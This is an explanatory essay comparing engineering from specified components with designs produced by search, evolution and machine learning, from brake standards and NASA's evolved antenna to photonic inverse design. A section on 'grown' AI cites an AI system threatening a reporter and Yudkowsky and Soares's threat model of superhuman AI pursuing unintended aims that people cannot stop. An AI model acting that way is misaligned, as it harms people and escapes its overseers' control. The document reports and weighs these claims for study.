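# Engineering without component specifications: evolved and learned designs and their safety

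## Specifying parts and searching for a whole

Engineers usually build complicated machines from parts whose behaviour is specified in advance. The pump in a dishwasher has a data sheet, and so does the bearing inside the pump. Biological evolution produces working organisms without specifications, and engineers now use similar methods, in which a computer generates candidate designs, scores each one as a whole, and keeps or adjusts those that score best. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, as do numerical optimisation and machine learning, with some differences. These methods have produced antennas, circuits and the neural networks that cars use to recognise pedestrians. Most established ways of showing that a machine is safe begin with specifications of what its parts should do. A design without them needs other evidence of safety, and engineers disagree about whether enough of it can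 exist.

### Growing cars

In early 2022 Pavel Chvykov, who researches swarms of simple robots, raised the matter in a blog post, *Can we grow cars instead of building them?* He imagined a tree that bears finished cars, then questioned the distinction between growing and building. He suggested that aliens who could not tell people apart from the surrounding chemistry would mistake a car factory for a plant that grows cars unaided. If they wanted a different model of car, they might put two factories side by side and hope for a hybrid.

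In a follow-up, *Building cars we don't understand*, Chvykov answers that the difference between building and growing lies in what people know about the design. It cannot be the amount of human labour, because a factory run entirely by robots would still be building cars, with every step worked out by engineers. An apple tree makes apples although nobody planned them, and biologists still only partly understand how. To grow a car would be to hand the design to a learning process that optimises criteria such as speed and comfort, and that produces the details without an engineer working them out.

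Readers joked in reply that the horse is already a growable car. People have in fact bred horses for transport for thousands of years without specifying a single tendon. One reader added that the apple is a poor example of effortless growth, because most apples are man-made hybrids that growers propagate by grafting, and getting them to a shop takes a good deal of technology. Trees grown from seed give edible fruit, but less consistently and with more land and water.

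Breeders also cannot produce a horse to a precise performance specification, such as the US legal requirement that cars be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.

### One brake, from rule to test bench

A component specification states what a part must do and under what conditions. Engineers write it before or during design, and someone can then check the part against it without the rest of the system.

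They start with the whole car. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The rule also fixes the operating conditions, meaning the range of circumstances in which the requirement holds: air between 0 and 40 °C, brakes between 65 and 100 °C at the start, a pedal force of at most 500 newtons, a road surface with a stated grip. For cars tested at a lower speed the limit is

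S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

with S in metres and V in km/h. The formula fits a car that rolls on at full speed for 0.36 of a second and then slows at a steady 6.4 metres per second squared.

That limit applies to the whole car, and the carmaker can choose how to meet it. The carmaker divides the job among parts. The pedal raises the pressure in the brake fluid, flexible hoses carry the pressure across the moving suspension, and pistons press the pads against the discs. Each part then has its own requirements. A hose must not burst, must withstand bending every time the wheel steers or bounces, and must not swell much, because swelling takes up fluid that should be moving the pads.

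A separate federal standard sets numerical requirements for these needs. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 106 Brake Hoses* (2008), the US road-safety regulator's manual for the laboratories it hires, describes the tests, which are done without a car. A technician fills a hose with water, raises the pressure to 4,000 pounds per square inch, holds it there for two minutes and then raises it past 5,000, or past 7,000 for the narrowest hoses. Other hoses from the same batch spend 70 hours at about −46 °C before the technician bends them round a wooden cylinder and looks for cracks. Others must withstand a slow pull of 325 pounds. A part requirement can be as short as one line. One that NHTSA cites requires only that a hose survive 35 hours of non-stop bending on a machine without bursting.

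A laboratory can find that a brake hose fails its test without knowing which car the hose will go into. If every hose passes and the car still stops too late, engineers can check the other parts, or check whether they divided the job of braking wrongly among the parts.

Space engineers follow the same procedure. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition*, part of its guidance for systems engineers, uses the example of a device that steers a rocket by swivelling the engine. The first requirement is only that the device "shall provide vehicle control" about two axes. The document then replaces this with four requirements that can be checked, each with a tolerance: a maximum swivel of 9 degrees (plus or minus 0.1), a rate of 5 degrees per second, a force of 40,000 pounds, and a frequency response of 20 hertz.

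### How search works

Search produces a design by generating candidates, scoring each as a whole, and keeping or adjusting the best. Here, the score is called the objective and the result a searched design. As an invented example, suppose engineers use a small evolutionary algorithm to design a brake pedal arm that is light but doesn't bend too far.

1. Encode. Divide the arm into 20 cells, each either steel or empty, and write a candidate as a string of 20 ones and zeros. A little over a million such strings exist. Begin with 50 random ones.
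2. Score. Simulate a press of 500 newtons on each candidate. Its score is its mass in grams, at 30 grams a cell, plus 200 points for every millimetre it bends beyond 2. Low scores are good. A solid arm scores 600. An arm with 14 steel cells that bends 1.6 millimetres scores 420, while one with 11 cells that bends 5 millimetres scores 330 + 600 = 930.
3. Select. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
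4. Vary. Make 40 new strings. For each, cut two of the survivors at the same random point, join the front of one to the back of the other, and flip each digit with a probability of one in twenty.
5. Repeat. A hundred rounds take about 4,000 simulations, which cover at most 0.4 per cent of the possible arms.

No one specifies what the thirteenth cell is for. A steel cell that touches nothing adds 30 points but no stiffness, so strings that contain one tend to drop out. This selection is the only substitute for a designer's reasons. Engineers who distrust their simulation can instead build and test every candidate, which takes longer but includes physical effects that the simulation leaves out.

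Gradient-based optimisation usually keeps a single candidate and improves it by calculation. Give each cell a thickness in place of a one or a zero, and call the list of twenty thicknesses θ and the score L(θ). Calculus then yields the gradient ∇L, a list of twenty slopes, each showing how fast the score would rise if that one thickness grew slightly. The computer moves every thickness a small step against its slope,

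θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where η sets the size of the step, and then calculates again. Because each step adjusts every number at once in a useful direction, the method works even for neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. It needs a score that changes smoothly, though, and it can come to rest at a design that no small change improves even where a very different one would score better.

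Reinforcement learning searches for a way of acting, called a policy. An antilock brake, for example, measures wheel speed and adjusts brake pressure to limit slip. An engineer can write the rule for this adjustment, whereas a learning program would try different pressures in thousands of simulated stops and receive a reward after each one, higher for a shorter stop and lower for a locked wheel. The reward does not specify the right pressure at each moment, so the program has to infer which of several hundred earlier choices helped. Many versions do this by making choices more probable when they preceded above-average rewards, which amounts to estimating a gradient by trial and error. The policy also affects which data the program learns from, so a controller that never locks a wheel produces no data about locked wheels.

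Companies routinely use optimisation to solve logistics problems with millions of variables, as Gwern Branwen notes in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, and most robots could not operate without constant optimisation. A poor delivery plan is less dangerous than a poorly designed brake, since it mostly wastes fuel.

Any method engineers choose responds only to what the score measures. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021) draw a similar contrast between immune systems and computer defences. Natural selection tends to favour answers to problems that organisms have already met, whereas designers can in principle look ahead. They add that many engineered defences fail to do so.

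### Unspecified, not understood, self-assembling

Chvykov's account of growing conflates two ideas, that nobody specified the design and that nobody understands it. His readers' examples add a third, that the object assembles itself. Any of these can be true without the others.

One reader pictured a pocket-sized "seed" of tiny machines that absorbs the surrounding material and becomes a car. If people drew up the plans, the car would assemble itself but still be fully specified. The same reader then imagined an AI system filling in the engineering details from rough criteria, so that the car would still assemble itself but without a human specification. Another reader observed that nobody knows how to make a car even now, because there are too many steps for one person to know. That is true of any single person, but each part is documented, and somebody can read the documents for it.

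| Object | Did people specify the parts? | Do people understand it? | Does it assemble itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car from an all-robot factory | Yes | Yes, between them | No |
| Car from a seed that people designed | Yes | Yes, between them | Yes |
| Searched pedal arm | No | Yes, after analysis | No |
| Large trained neural network | No | Only in part | No |
| Horse | No | Only in part | Yes |

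Nobody specified the cells of the pedal arm in the table, yet an engineer with a stress diagram could explain most of them in an afternoon. Understanding can be partial and can come after the design is finished, but a specification has to be written before or during the work, because its purpose is to set requirements that the part can be tested against.

### Terms for describing how parts fit together

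Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts with many connections inside them and few between them. A bicycle is highly modular because a rider can replace the front wheel with another if the axle and rim have the right dimensions. Those dimensions belong to the wheel's interface, the stated inputs, outputs and limits through which a part connects to the rest of the system. A knitted jumper has little modularity because pulling one loose thread can unravel the stitches around it.

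Redundancy means having several identical parts that can do the same job. Most cars, for example, have two hydraulic brake circuits that work the same way, and under the federal rule a car must still be able to stop from 100 km/h within 168 metres when one circuit is disabled.

Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that structurally different parts have partly overlapping functions. An electric car, for example, can slow down with its friction brakes or by running its motor as a generator. The overlap is partial because the motor provides only some of the braking and the friction brakes return no energy to the battery. But if the brake fluid boils in both hydraulic circuits, the motor can still help slow the car. Schrom and colleagues describe a comparable benefit across populations, where differences in people's immune genes keep a parasite from evading everyone's defenses at once, and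 a mixture of operating systems may protect a computer network.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions and belongs to no single part. In *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, Abbott gives the example of day and night, which come from the earth's rotation together with the sun's light. Emergent behaviour can be expected, and even planned. Abbott calls a property emergent if people can specify it independently of how the system produces it, and by that definition a car's stopping distance is emergent too.

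Robustness means keeping a function despite a specified kind of disturbance. An umbrella is robust to rain but much less robust to wind, so a buyer learns little from hearing that something is "robust" unless the seller says what it is robust to.

### Four views and what divides them

Supporters of specified parts argue that engineers can trace faults, and make a case for safety before anyone gets hurt, only if they have written down what each part must do and checked that it does it. Those who favor search argue that scoring whole candidates finds good designs that no engineer would have planned. Chvykov goes further in *Designing environments to select designs*, suggesting that a well-chosen environment can do the selecting. Another view, drawn from organisms, is that machines should have different parts with overlapping functions, so that they keep working when one part fails in a way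 their makers did not foresee. Others would use search only to design the inside of parts whose interfaces and limits people have specified, and would check those limits separately.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does search tend to produce parts that people can separate and understand? Do searched designs come to rely on conditions that nobody listed, such as the temperature of one laboratory? How well do they hold up when something breaks or the job changes? Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the hardest question is how much of it can come from testing the whole system when there are no part specifications to test against.

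## The case for specified parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) explained the advantage of building from parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 pieces, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

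Suppose the chance of a call is 1 per cent at each step. Tempus needs 1,000 undisturbed steps in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora needs only ten in a row, and 0.99^10 is about 0.90. He has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes nine out of ten at the first attempt. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. The true figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon charged Hora five steps for every attempt, though most attempts run to the full ten. If q is the probability that a step goes undisturbed, completing n steps in a row takes on average

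(1/qⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

steps, including the wasted ones. The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

| Chance of a call at each step | Average steps per watch, Tempus | Average steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | About 2.3 million | 1,174 |

With no calls, Hora does 11 per cent more work than Tempus because he has to join up his units. With a call every thousand steps, he does about a third less work than Tempus. His method is indispensable only when interruptions are frequent.

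Simon wanted to explain evolution as well as craftsmanship. Chance combinations that are stable can become material for larger ones, so complex forms with stable intermediate stages should appear much sooner than those without them. He made a similar point about problem solving, using a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who must get all ten right at once should expect to try fifty billion billion combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief should expect to need only about 500 tries.

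Stable units helped Hora whether or not he wrote anything down about them, and Simon expected blind evolution to produce them too. The story therefore supports having parts, but the case for specifying them in advance starts from another of Simon's ideas, about how people understand complicated things.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If T_i is the temperature of cubicle i, and all the cubicles are the same size, then

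dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i)

where r_ij measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large inside a room, no more than some small number ε through a wall between rooms, and zero where two cubicles do not touch. Within hours each room settles at a single temperature, almost regardless of its neighbours. Over several days the rooms even out. After the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

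An engineer who works on one part of such a system needs only a summary of the others. A component specification provides that summary, which lets a laboratory test a brake hose without a car. Simon allowed, however, that people may see hierarchies everywhere partly because they fail to notice or understand other kinds of system.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it easy to change. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas remarked that the programs people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular. He thought programmers were drawing the boundaries in the wrong places.

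Parnas compared two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints every version in alphabetical order. "Hot brake fluid" therefore also appears as "brake fluid hot" and "fluid hot brake". Most programmers would write one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and a master module to run them in order. Everyone writing these modules has to know exactly how the text is stored in memory. In Parnas's alternative, only the author of a line-storage module needs to know that, and the other modules get characters from that module by position.

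If someone later decides to stop packing four characters into each word of memory, every module has to change in the conventional version, but only one has to change in the alternative. Parnas's rule is to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then design each module to hide one of them from the others.

Parnas also noted that both versions could produce identical running programs. They would differ in the documents that people use to divide the work and make changes. This matters for searched designs because even one with tidy parts comes with no record of what each part is for or what other parts may assume about it. His evidence was modest, though. The indexing program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas described his judgement that the alternative was easier to understand as subjective.

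### Flint's argument from trust

Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, developed these ideas into a case against relying on search. In *Search versus design* (2020), he describes design as a loop with two phases. During construction, an engineer puts existing materials together and learns how they behave. During factorization, the engineer rearranges the result into pieces with simple, accurate descriptions, which Flint calls stories. A piece together with its story is an abstraction layer. A builder putting up a shed needs to know that a length of timber will bear the roof and won't bend, but not how the sawmill cut it.

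"Accurate" here means that people who act as if the story were true are neither harmed nor surprised. Flint defines an artefact as comprehensible if its parts are themselves comprehensible and joining them takes only a limited amount of further construction. Someone checking a car can then move from the car to the engine to the engine's parts without keeping the whole machine in mind.

Search, for Flint, is construction without factorization. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

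1. Good test results are enough to justify trust in a simple artefact. Before people trust a complex one with lives, they also need to understand how it works.
2. They can understand a complex artefact only through simple, accurate stories about its parts.
3. Most possible artefacts have no such stories, so a process that doesn't aim for them will rarely produce an artefact that has them.
4. Designers aim for such stories, while search, as engineers normally use it, scores only performance.
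5. People therefore lack good grounds for trusting complex artefacts that come from search.

Flint's main example is a hypothetical neural network that learns to sort whole numbers from smallest to largest and passes every test. He deliberately chose an easy task, for which a computer can generate unlimited examples with correct answers. But the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and Flint would not trust the network with people's lives beyond those limits. He would first want to take it apart and write down what each piece does.

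A programmer could instead write instructions that insert each number at its proper place in a sorted list. A list of one number is already sorted, and each insertion keeps it sorted. The method must therefore work for a list of any length the computer can hold, so nobody needs to test every possible list.

Flint concedes that he chose a problem with a known direct solution. In 2020, search could produce a program that told cats from dogs, but nobody knew how to write one by hand. For such tasks, engineers who insist on specified parts may be unable to build a working system.

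Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives a reason to doubt that search must produce incomprehensible results. In Flint's account of her argument, a finite set of data cannot single out one best model. Many models will perform almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. Her group searches for short lists of if-then rules and similar models. If she is right, engineers can often get comprehensible results by searching among comprehensible candidates, though the search is harder.

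Flint welcomes this work but thinks it too restrictive, because people can also understand complicated machines that come with good manuals. He wants a process that produces the machine and the manual together. He is less impressed by explanations added afterwards. Mike Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained networks for medical tasks so that readable decision trees would approximate their answers. On one task the tree and the network agreed in only 85 to 90 per cent of cases, and the tree could not explain the network's answers in the rest.

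Flint could say in 2020 that nobody had automated design, but AI systems that write ordinary, documented programs have since weakened that claim. His premise about trust is more open to dispute, because a long record of use might justify trust in a complex machine, as it did with horses.

### Fault trees, traceability and repair

Specifications also let engineers reason about failures before they happen. To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with an event to avoid, such as a car losing all its friction brakes, and works backwards to the part failures that could cause it. The engineer joins failures with an AND gate if they must all occur to cause the event, or with an OR gate if any one is enough.

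A simplified example, with invented numbers, is a car with two hydraulic brake circuits. A circuit fails if its hose bursts or its seal leaks. Each of these has a probability of 0.0001 in a year, so the circuit's probability of failure is about 0.0002. If the circuits fail independently, the probability of losing both is 0.0002 × 0.0002, or 0.00000004. The car also loses its brakes if the pedal linkage breaks, which has a probability of 0.000001. The linkage therefore accounts for about 96 per cent of the risk, so strengthening it would make the car much safer than improving the hoses would.

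The multiplication is valid only if the circuits fail independently. Suppose boiling brake fluid disables both at once, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. That shared cause would be ten times as likely as a broken linkage.

Each box in the tree needs a specification, because nobody can say that a hose has failed until someone has stated what it should do. The searched pedal arm described earlier could appear only as a single box, because its cells have no specifications.

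Engineers also keep records that link each requirement to the need behind it, the part that meets it and the test that checks it. Aviation rules for software depend on this practice, called traceability. For the brakes, a reviewer could trace the 70-metre stopping limit to the limit on how far a hose may swell, and then to the laboratory test for swelling. Reviewers can also find requirements that have no test and parts linked to no requirement, which may be useless or may do something nobody asked for. When a supplier changes the rubber, engineers can use the same links to see which tests to repeat. In a trained neural network, comparable links can exist only for the network as a whole, not for its individual parts.

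When something goes wrong, specifications narrow the search for the fault. A 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes lists this among the benefits of modules, because programmers can trace an error to one module and confine the detailed search to it. Specifications can also mislead. While Flint was writing a small program, a Google service returned an error code that by convention means "access forbidden", so he spent some time on his log-in procedure. The convention had given him a wrong expectation, but it was precise enough to test. He tried the names of projects that did and did not exist, and found that the service returned that code for projects that didn't exist yet.

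Fixing a problem can be harder than finding it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the US Space Shuttle flew with unresolved problems. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly anyway. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank during launch, and every attempt to fix this failed. NASA had records of the problems, but managers still had to decide whether to launch.

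### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who co-wrote that analysis, objects that accidents also happen when every part meets its specification. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes such an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm.

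Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when a sensor signalled that the oil in a gearbox was low. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, as its specification required. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as the same kind of accident. Its software interpreted sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed. Slides by Leveson from 2011 add an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw. Software meant to prevent the thrust reversers from operating in flight treated the aircraft as still airborne after it landed, partly because the wheels were hydroplaning.

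Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Fault trees can obscure this distinction because they usually represent failures. Leveson criticizes trees that include a box marked "Software Fails", because in most accidents involving software, the software did what its programmers intended.

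She also does not think duplicating parts is a general answer. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, all the software problems came from the software added to manage the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

Supporters of specified parts can accept all of this, because Leveson's remedy also depends on stating requirements in advance. She treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers write down constraints on how the whole system may behave, then work out which valves, programs, operators and managers will enforce each one and what information they need. For the reactor, one constraint might be that cooling water must flow at the full rate whenever catalyst is present. An engineer who had written down this constraint could have seen that it conflicted with the instruction to leave every control alone.

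Designers can also reduce the number of interactions that need constraints. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can often choose a simpler, more loosely coupled design. Air traffic control, in their view, is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and strictly limited how aircraft pass between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This near-decomposable design prevents many accidents that nobody could have listed individually.

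However, Leveson's constraints do not require engineers to specify everything inside a controller. An engineer might enforce the cooling constraint with a separate device that opens the water valve, and let a learning program produce the rest. Leveson makes a strong case for stating what a system must never do, but leaves open how detailed the specifications of its parts must be.

### "Grown, not crafted"

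Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the argument to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They contend that companies grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Soares compares training to adjusting trillions of knobs, trillions of times. He says people understand the process that adjusts the knobs, but they don't quite know why the finished machine can hold a conversation, and if it threatens a reporter, they can't work out exactly why.

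Some AI developers describe their work similarly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure.

For contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's play.

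The supplement also describes a repair to a grown system. In late 2024 many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, and had trained another AI system to summarise the results in English. When the model got the question wrong, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a list of dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those activations, and the model gave the right answer.

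Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares also note that a fix of that kind would have been trivial in a five-line program. They guess, without a calculation, that in early 2025 research into the insides of AI systems was between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as far along as it needed to be. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, however, told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding those insides. Martin Casado, a partner who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged that it was untrue.

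Deep Blue is a favourable example of specified software. Leveson warns that programmers can easily write code whose behaviour nobody can predict under all conditions, because no physical limit stops them from making it too complicated. Researchers have also come to understand grown systems better. By 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand*, they had helped to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks.

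Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in the law and security publication Lawfare, draw a much larger conclusion, that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. For that to follow from the way the systems are made, such a system would also have to act on aims its makers did not intend, and people would have to be unable to stop it. The comparison with crafted software supports the narrower claim that the makers of a grown system cannot reliably trace its faults or predict its behaviour from its internal structure.

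### Premises that evidence could settle

Flint claims that search rarely produces parts that can be described simply and accurately. Simon's account of evolution gives some reason to expect otherwise, and Flint allows that natural selection probably favours separable parts slightly, since a genome can store only so much information. Researchers can test the claim by measuring how far evolved and learned designs divide into separable parts.

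Researchers could test the claim about repair just as directly by planting the same number of faults in a specified design and a searched one that perform equally well, then timing engineers as they look for the faults. Parnas's count of how many modules have to change is a step toward such a test, but he applied it to only one small program. Flint's evidence from practice consists of notes on about five hours of his own programming.

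Whether tests of a whole machine can justify trusting it is partly a statistical question, which depends on how rare its failures have to be. But no experiment can decide how much risk people should accept. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can give people information that helps them decide, but not a definitive answer.

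## The case for search

An engineer who has to specify every part can choose only among designs that people know how to divide up and reason about. Supporters of search argue that many of the best designs lie outside that set.

The designs that people can divide into specified parts are a subset of all the designs a factory could make for a job, so the best design in the full set is at least as good as the best in the subset. To show that search is worth using, its supporters also need evidence that the full set contains clearly better designs and that a search can find one with reasonable effort. Simon's thief could open the safe in about 500 tries only because each dial clicked when it reached the right setting. A search through a huge set of designs likewise needs scores that improve when a candidate is partly right.

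### What human designers rule out

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands made the argument about electronic circuits in the mid-1990s, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. People cope with complex systems by dividing them into pieces that interact as little as possible, like the rooms in Simon's building, and then dividing any piece that is still too complicated. Some complex systems have no such division, or none that people can easily see, so this method will miss them.

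Designers also add rules that make a circuit easier to analyse. In most digital chips a clock makes every part change state in step, so engineers can ignore what the transistors do between ticks. The transistors would work without a clock, and a circuit that used their behaviour between ticks might do the same job with fewer of them. An evolutionary algorithm that scores circuits only on performance needs neither the clock nor the division of the circuit into pieces.

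Thompson and his colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to control a robot with two sonars and two motors. The circuit had 32 bits of memory and a few other storage elements, and it kept the robot away from walls by turning the sonar echoes directly into pulses for the motors. A conventional designer would probably have built one stage to measure distances, another to choose a direction and a third to drive the wheels. Thompson and his colleagues attribute the circuit's efficiency to evolving it as real hardware and to letting evolution set many of the constraints on its timing. Thompson later evolved a circuit that could tell two tones apart without a clock.

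They acknowledged that evolution needs a very large number of trials, and that an adequate simulation can take as long as trials on the real machine. Avoiding walls is an easy task, so better evidence comes from harder problems that human designers have also worked on.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, consisted of three satellites about half a metre across, each with one antenna on top and one underneath. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design the antennas by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, some of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved an alternative.

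The requirements applied to the antenna as a whole. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and 15 across. Its electrical resistance to the signal, or impedance, had to be 50 ohms so that it matched the radio. At the transmitting frequency it could reflect less than 1 per cent of the power back towards the radio, and at the receiving frequency less than 4 per cent. Its gain had to be at least 0 decibels everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, which means it had to be at least as strong in those directions as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

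The team encoded each candidate as a short program for bending wire. One instruction adds a straight piece of a given length, and three others rotate the building direction about the x, y or z axis. A computer follows the instructions, starting from a fixed wire 0.4 centimetres long, and simulates the resulting antenna. In the first version, the computer made four copies of the wire and spaced them evenly around the centre.

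Each antenna received a score,

F = v × e × n

where v penalises reflected power, e measures how far the gain departs from its target, and n reflects the number of directions in which the gain is below the minimum. Lower scores are better, and halving any factor halves the total. The team gave no further credit for reducing reflections once they were comfortably inside the limit.

NASA changed the satellites' orbit while the first antenna was in its flight tests. The new orbit also required some gain near the vertical, where the symmetrical four-armed design had none. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely. Because the satellites would spin, the team also replaced n with a penalty for uneven gain around the antenna.

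The new score penalised large shortfalls more heavily. If the target in some direction is 2 decibels and the minimum is 0, an antenna with a gain of 1 decibel gets a penalty of 1 point. One with a gain of −1 gets 5 points, 2 for falling from the target to the minimum and 3 for the decibel below that. The computer then weighted the penalties by angle and added them up.

Within a month of the change, the team had designed a new antenna and built a prototype. The antenna, which looks like a bent paper clip, met the requirements in radio chamber tests and flew as one of the mission's antennas. Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

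On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas gave an efficiency of 38 per cent, two evolved antennas gave 93 per cent, and one of each gave 80 per cent. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and make, compared with about five for the contractor's, partly because it did not need an extra circuit to feed several wires with the right timing.

These large differences show that search beat one contractor's design, but the team made the comparison itself, and that design may not have been the best that people could do. The speed of the redesign is stronger evidence for search. When the requirements changed, the engineers mostly had to change how designs were scored and run the search again.

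Nobody specified what any individual bend in the antenna's wire was for, but the satellite's builders did have a component specification for the antenna as a whole. It set limits on mass, size, impedance and gain, and a laboratory could test the antenna against them without the satellite. The case is evidence for letting search design the inside of a part, but it gives no reason to stop specifying the part itself.

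### Shaping light on a chip

Photonic chips carry signals as light, guided along transparent strips called waveguides. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape for a component and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they specify the light fields they want and a computer finds an arrangement of material to produce them. *Inverse design and implementation of a wavelength demultiplexing grating coupler* (Piggott, Lu and colleagues, 2014) gave an early complete demonstration with a grating that sends two wavelengths into separate waveguides. According to *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues), the focus has since moved from single devices in university laboratories towards systems that could be produced on a larger scale.

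Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse-designed silicon nitride nanophotonics*, used the method to design three kinds of device. The wavelength splitters send two wavelengths of infrared light into different waveguides. The mode sorters do the same with two spatial patterns of light that share one wide waveguide. The mirrors reflect one pattern and block another. The objective for a mode sorter is to maximise the power that each incoming pattern delivers to its correct output.

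The design area for a small mode sorter is a square 8 micrometres on a side. The team simulated light on a grid with a spacing of 40 nanometres, so the square contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells. Each cell can be treated as a design variable p_i that runs from glass to silicon nitride. Intermediate values are allowed during the search so that the score changes smoothly. To improve the design, the computer must calculate how a small change in each cell would affect the score.

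The search program could measure how sensitive the device's performance is to each of its 40,000 cells by changing one cell at a time and simulating the device again. That would take 40,001 simulations for each step, or about eight million for a search of 200 steps. The adjoint method gets all 40,000 sensitivities from two simulations.

At a single frequency, the physics of light in the device reduces to a large set of linear equations,

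A(p) x = b

where b is the light entering the device, x is the field in every cell, and A describes how the cells affect one another, given the material in them. Changing p_i changes A, which changes the field. Differentiating both sides gives

∂x/∂p_i = −A⁻¹ (∂A/∂p_i) x

Let g be the list of slopes of the score f with respect to the field in each cell. Then

∂f/∂p_i = −gᵀ A⁻¹ (∂A/∂p_i) x

The expensive part, gᵀA⁻¹, is the same for every cell, so the computer needs to find it only once. It does this by solving

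Aᵀ λ = g

and then

∂f/∂p_i = −λᵀ (∂A/∂p_i) x

Solving for x is one simulation and solving for λ is the other. Because ∂A/∂p_i involves only cell i, each slope then takes little more than a multiplication. (Light fields are complex numbers, so in practice the computer also takes a real part at the end.)

A system with two cells shows that this works. Let A have p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 3 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, let b be (5, 0), and let the score be x₂. Solving for x gives (3, −1), so the score is −1. Since g is (0, 1), solving for λ gives (−0.2, 0.4). The slopes are −λ₁x₁ = 0.6 and −λ₂x₂ = 0.4. Increasing p₁ to 2.01 and solving again gives a score of about −0.994, which matches the slope of 0.6. With 40,000 cells the equations are larger, but the computer still solves only two sets of them.

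Physically, finding λ amounts to sending light backwards into the device from the desired output. Changing the material in a cell has the most effect where both the forward and the backward light are strong, and no effect where either is absent. A device with two incoming patterns needs a forward and a backward simulation for each. SPINS, the software the team used for most of its devices, calculates gradients this way.

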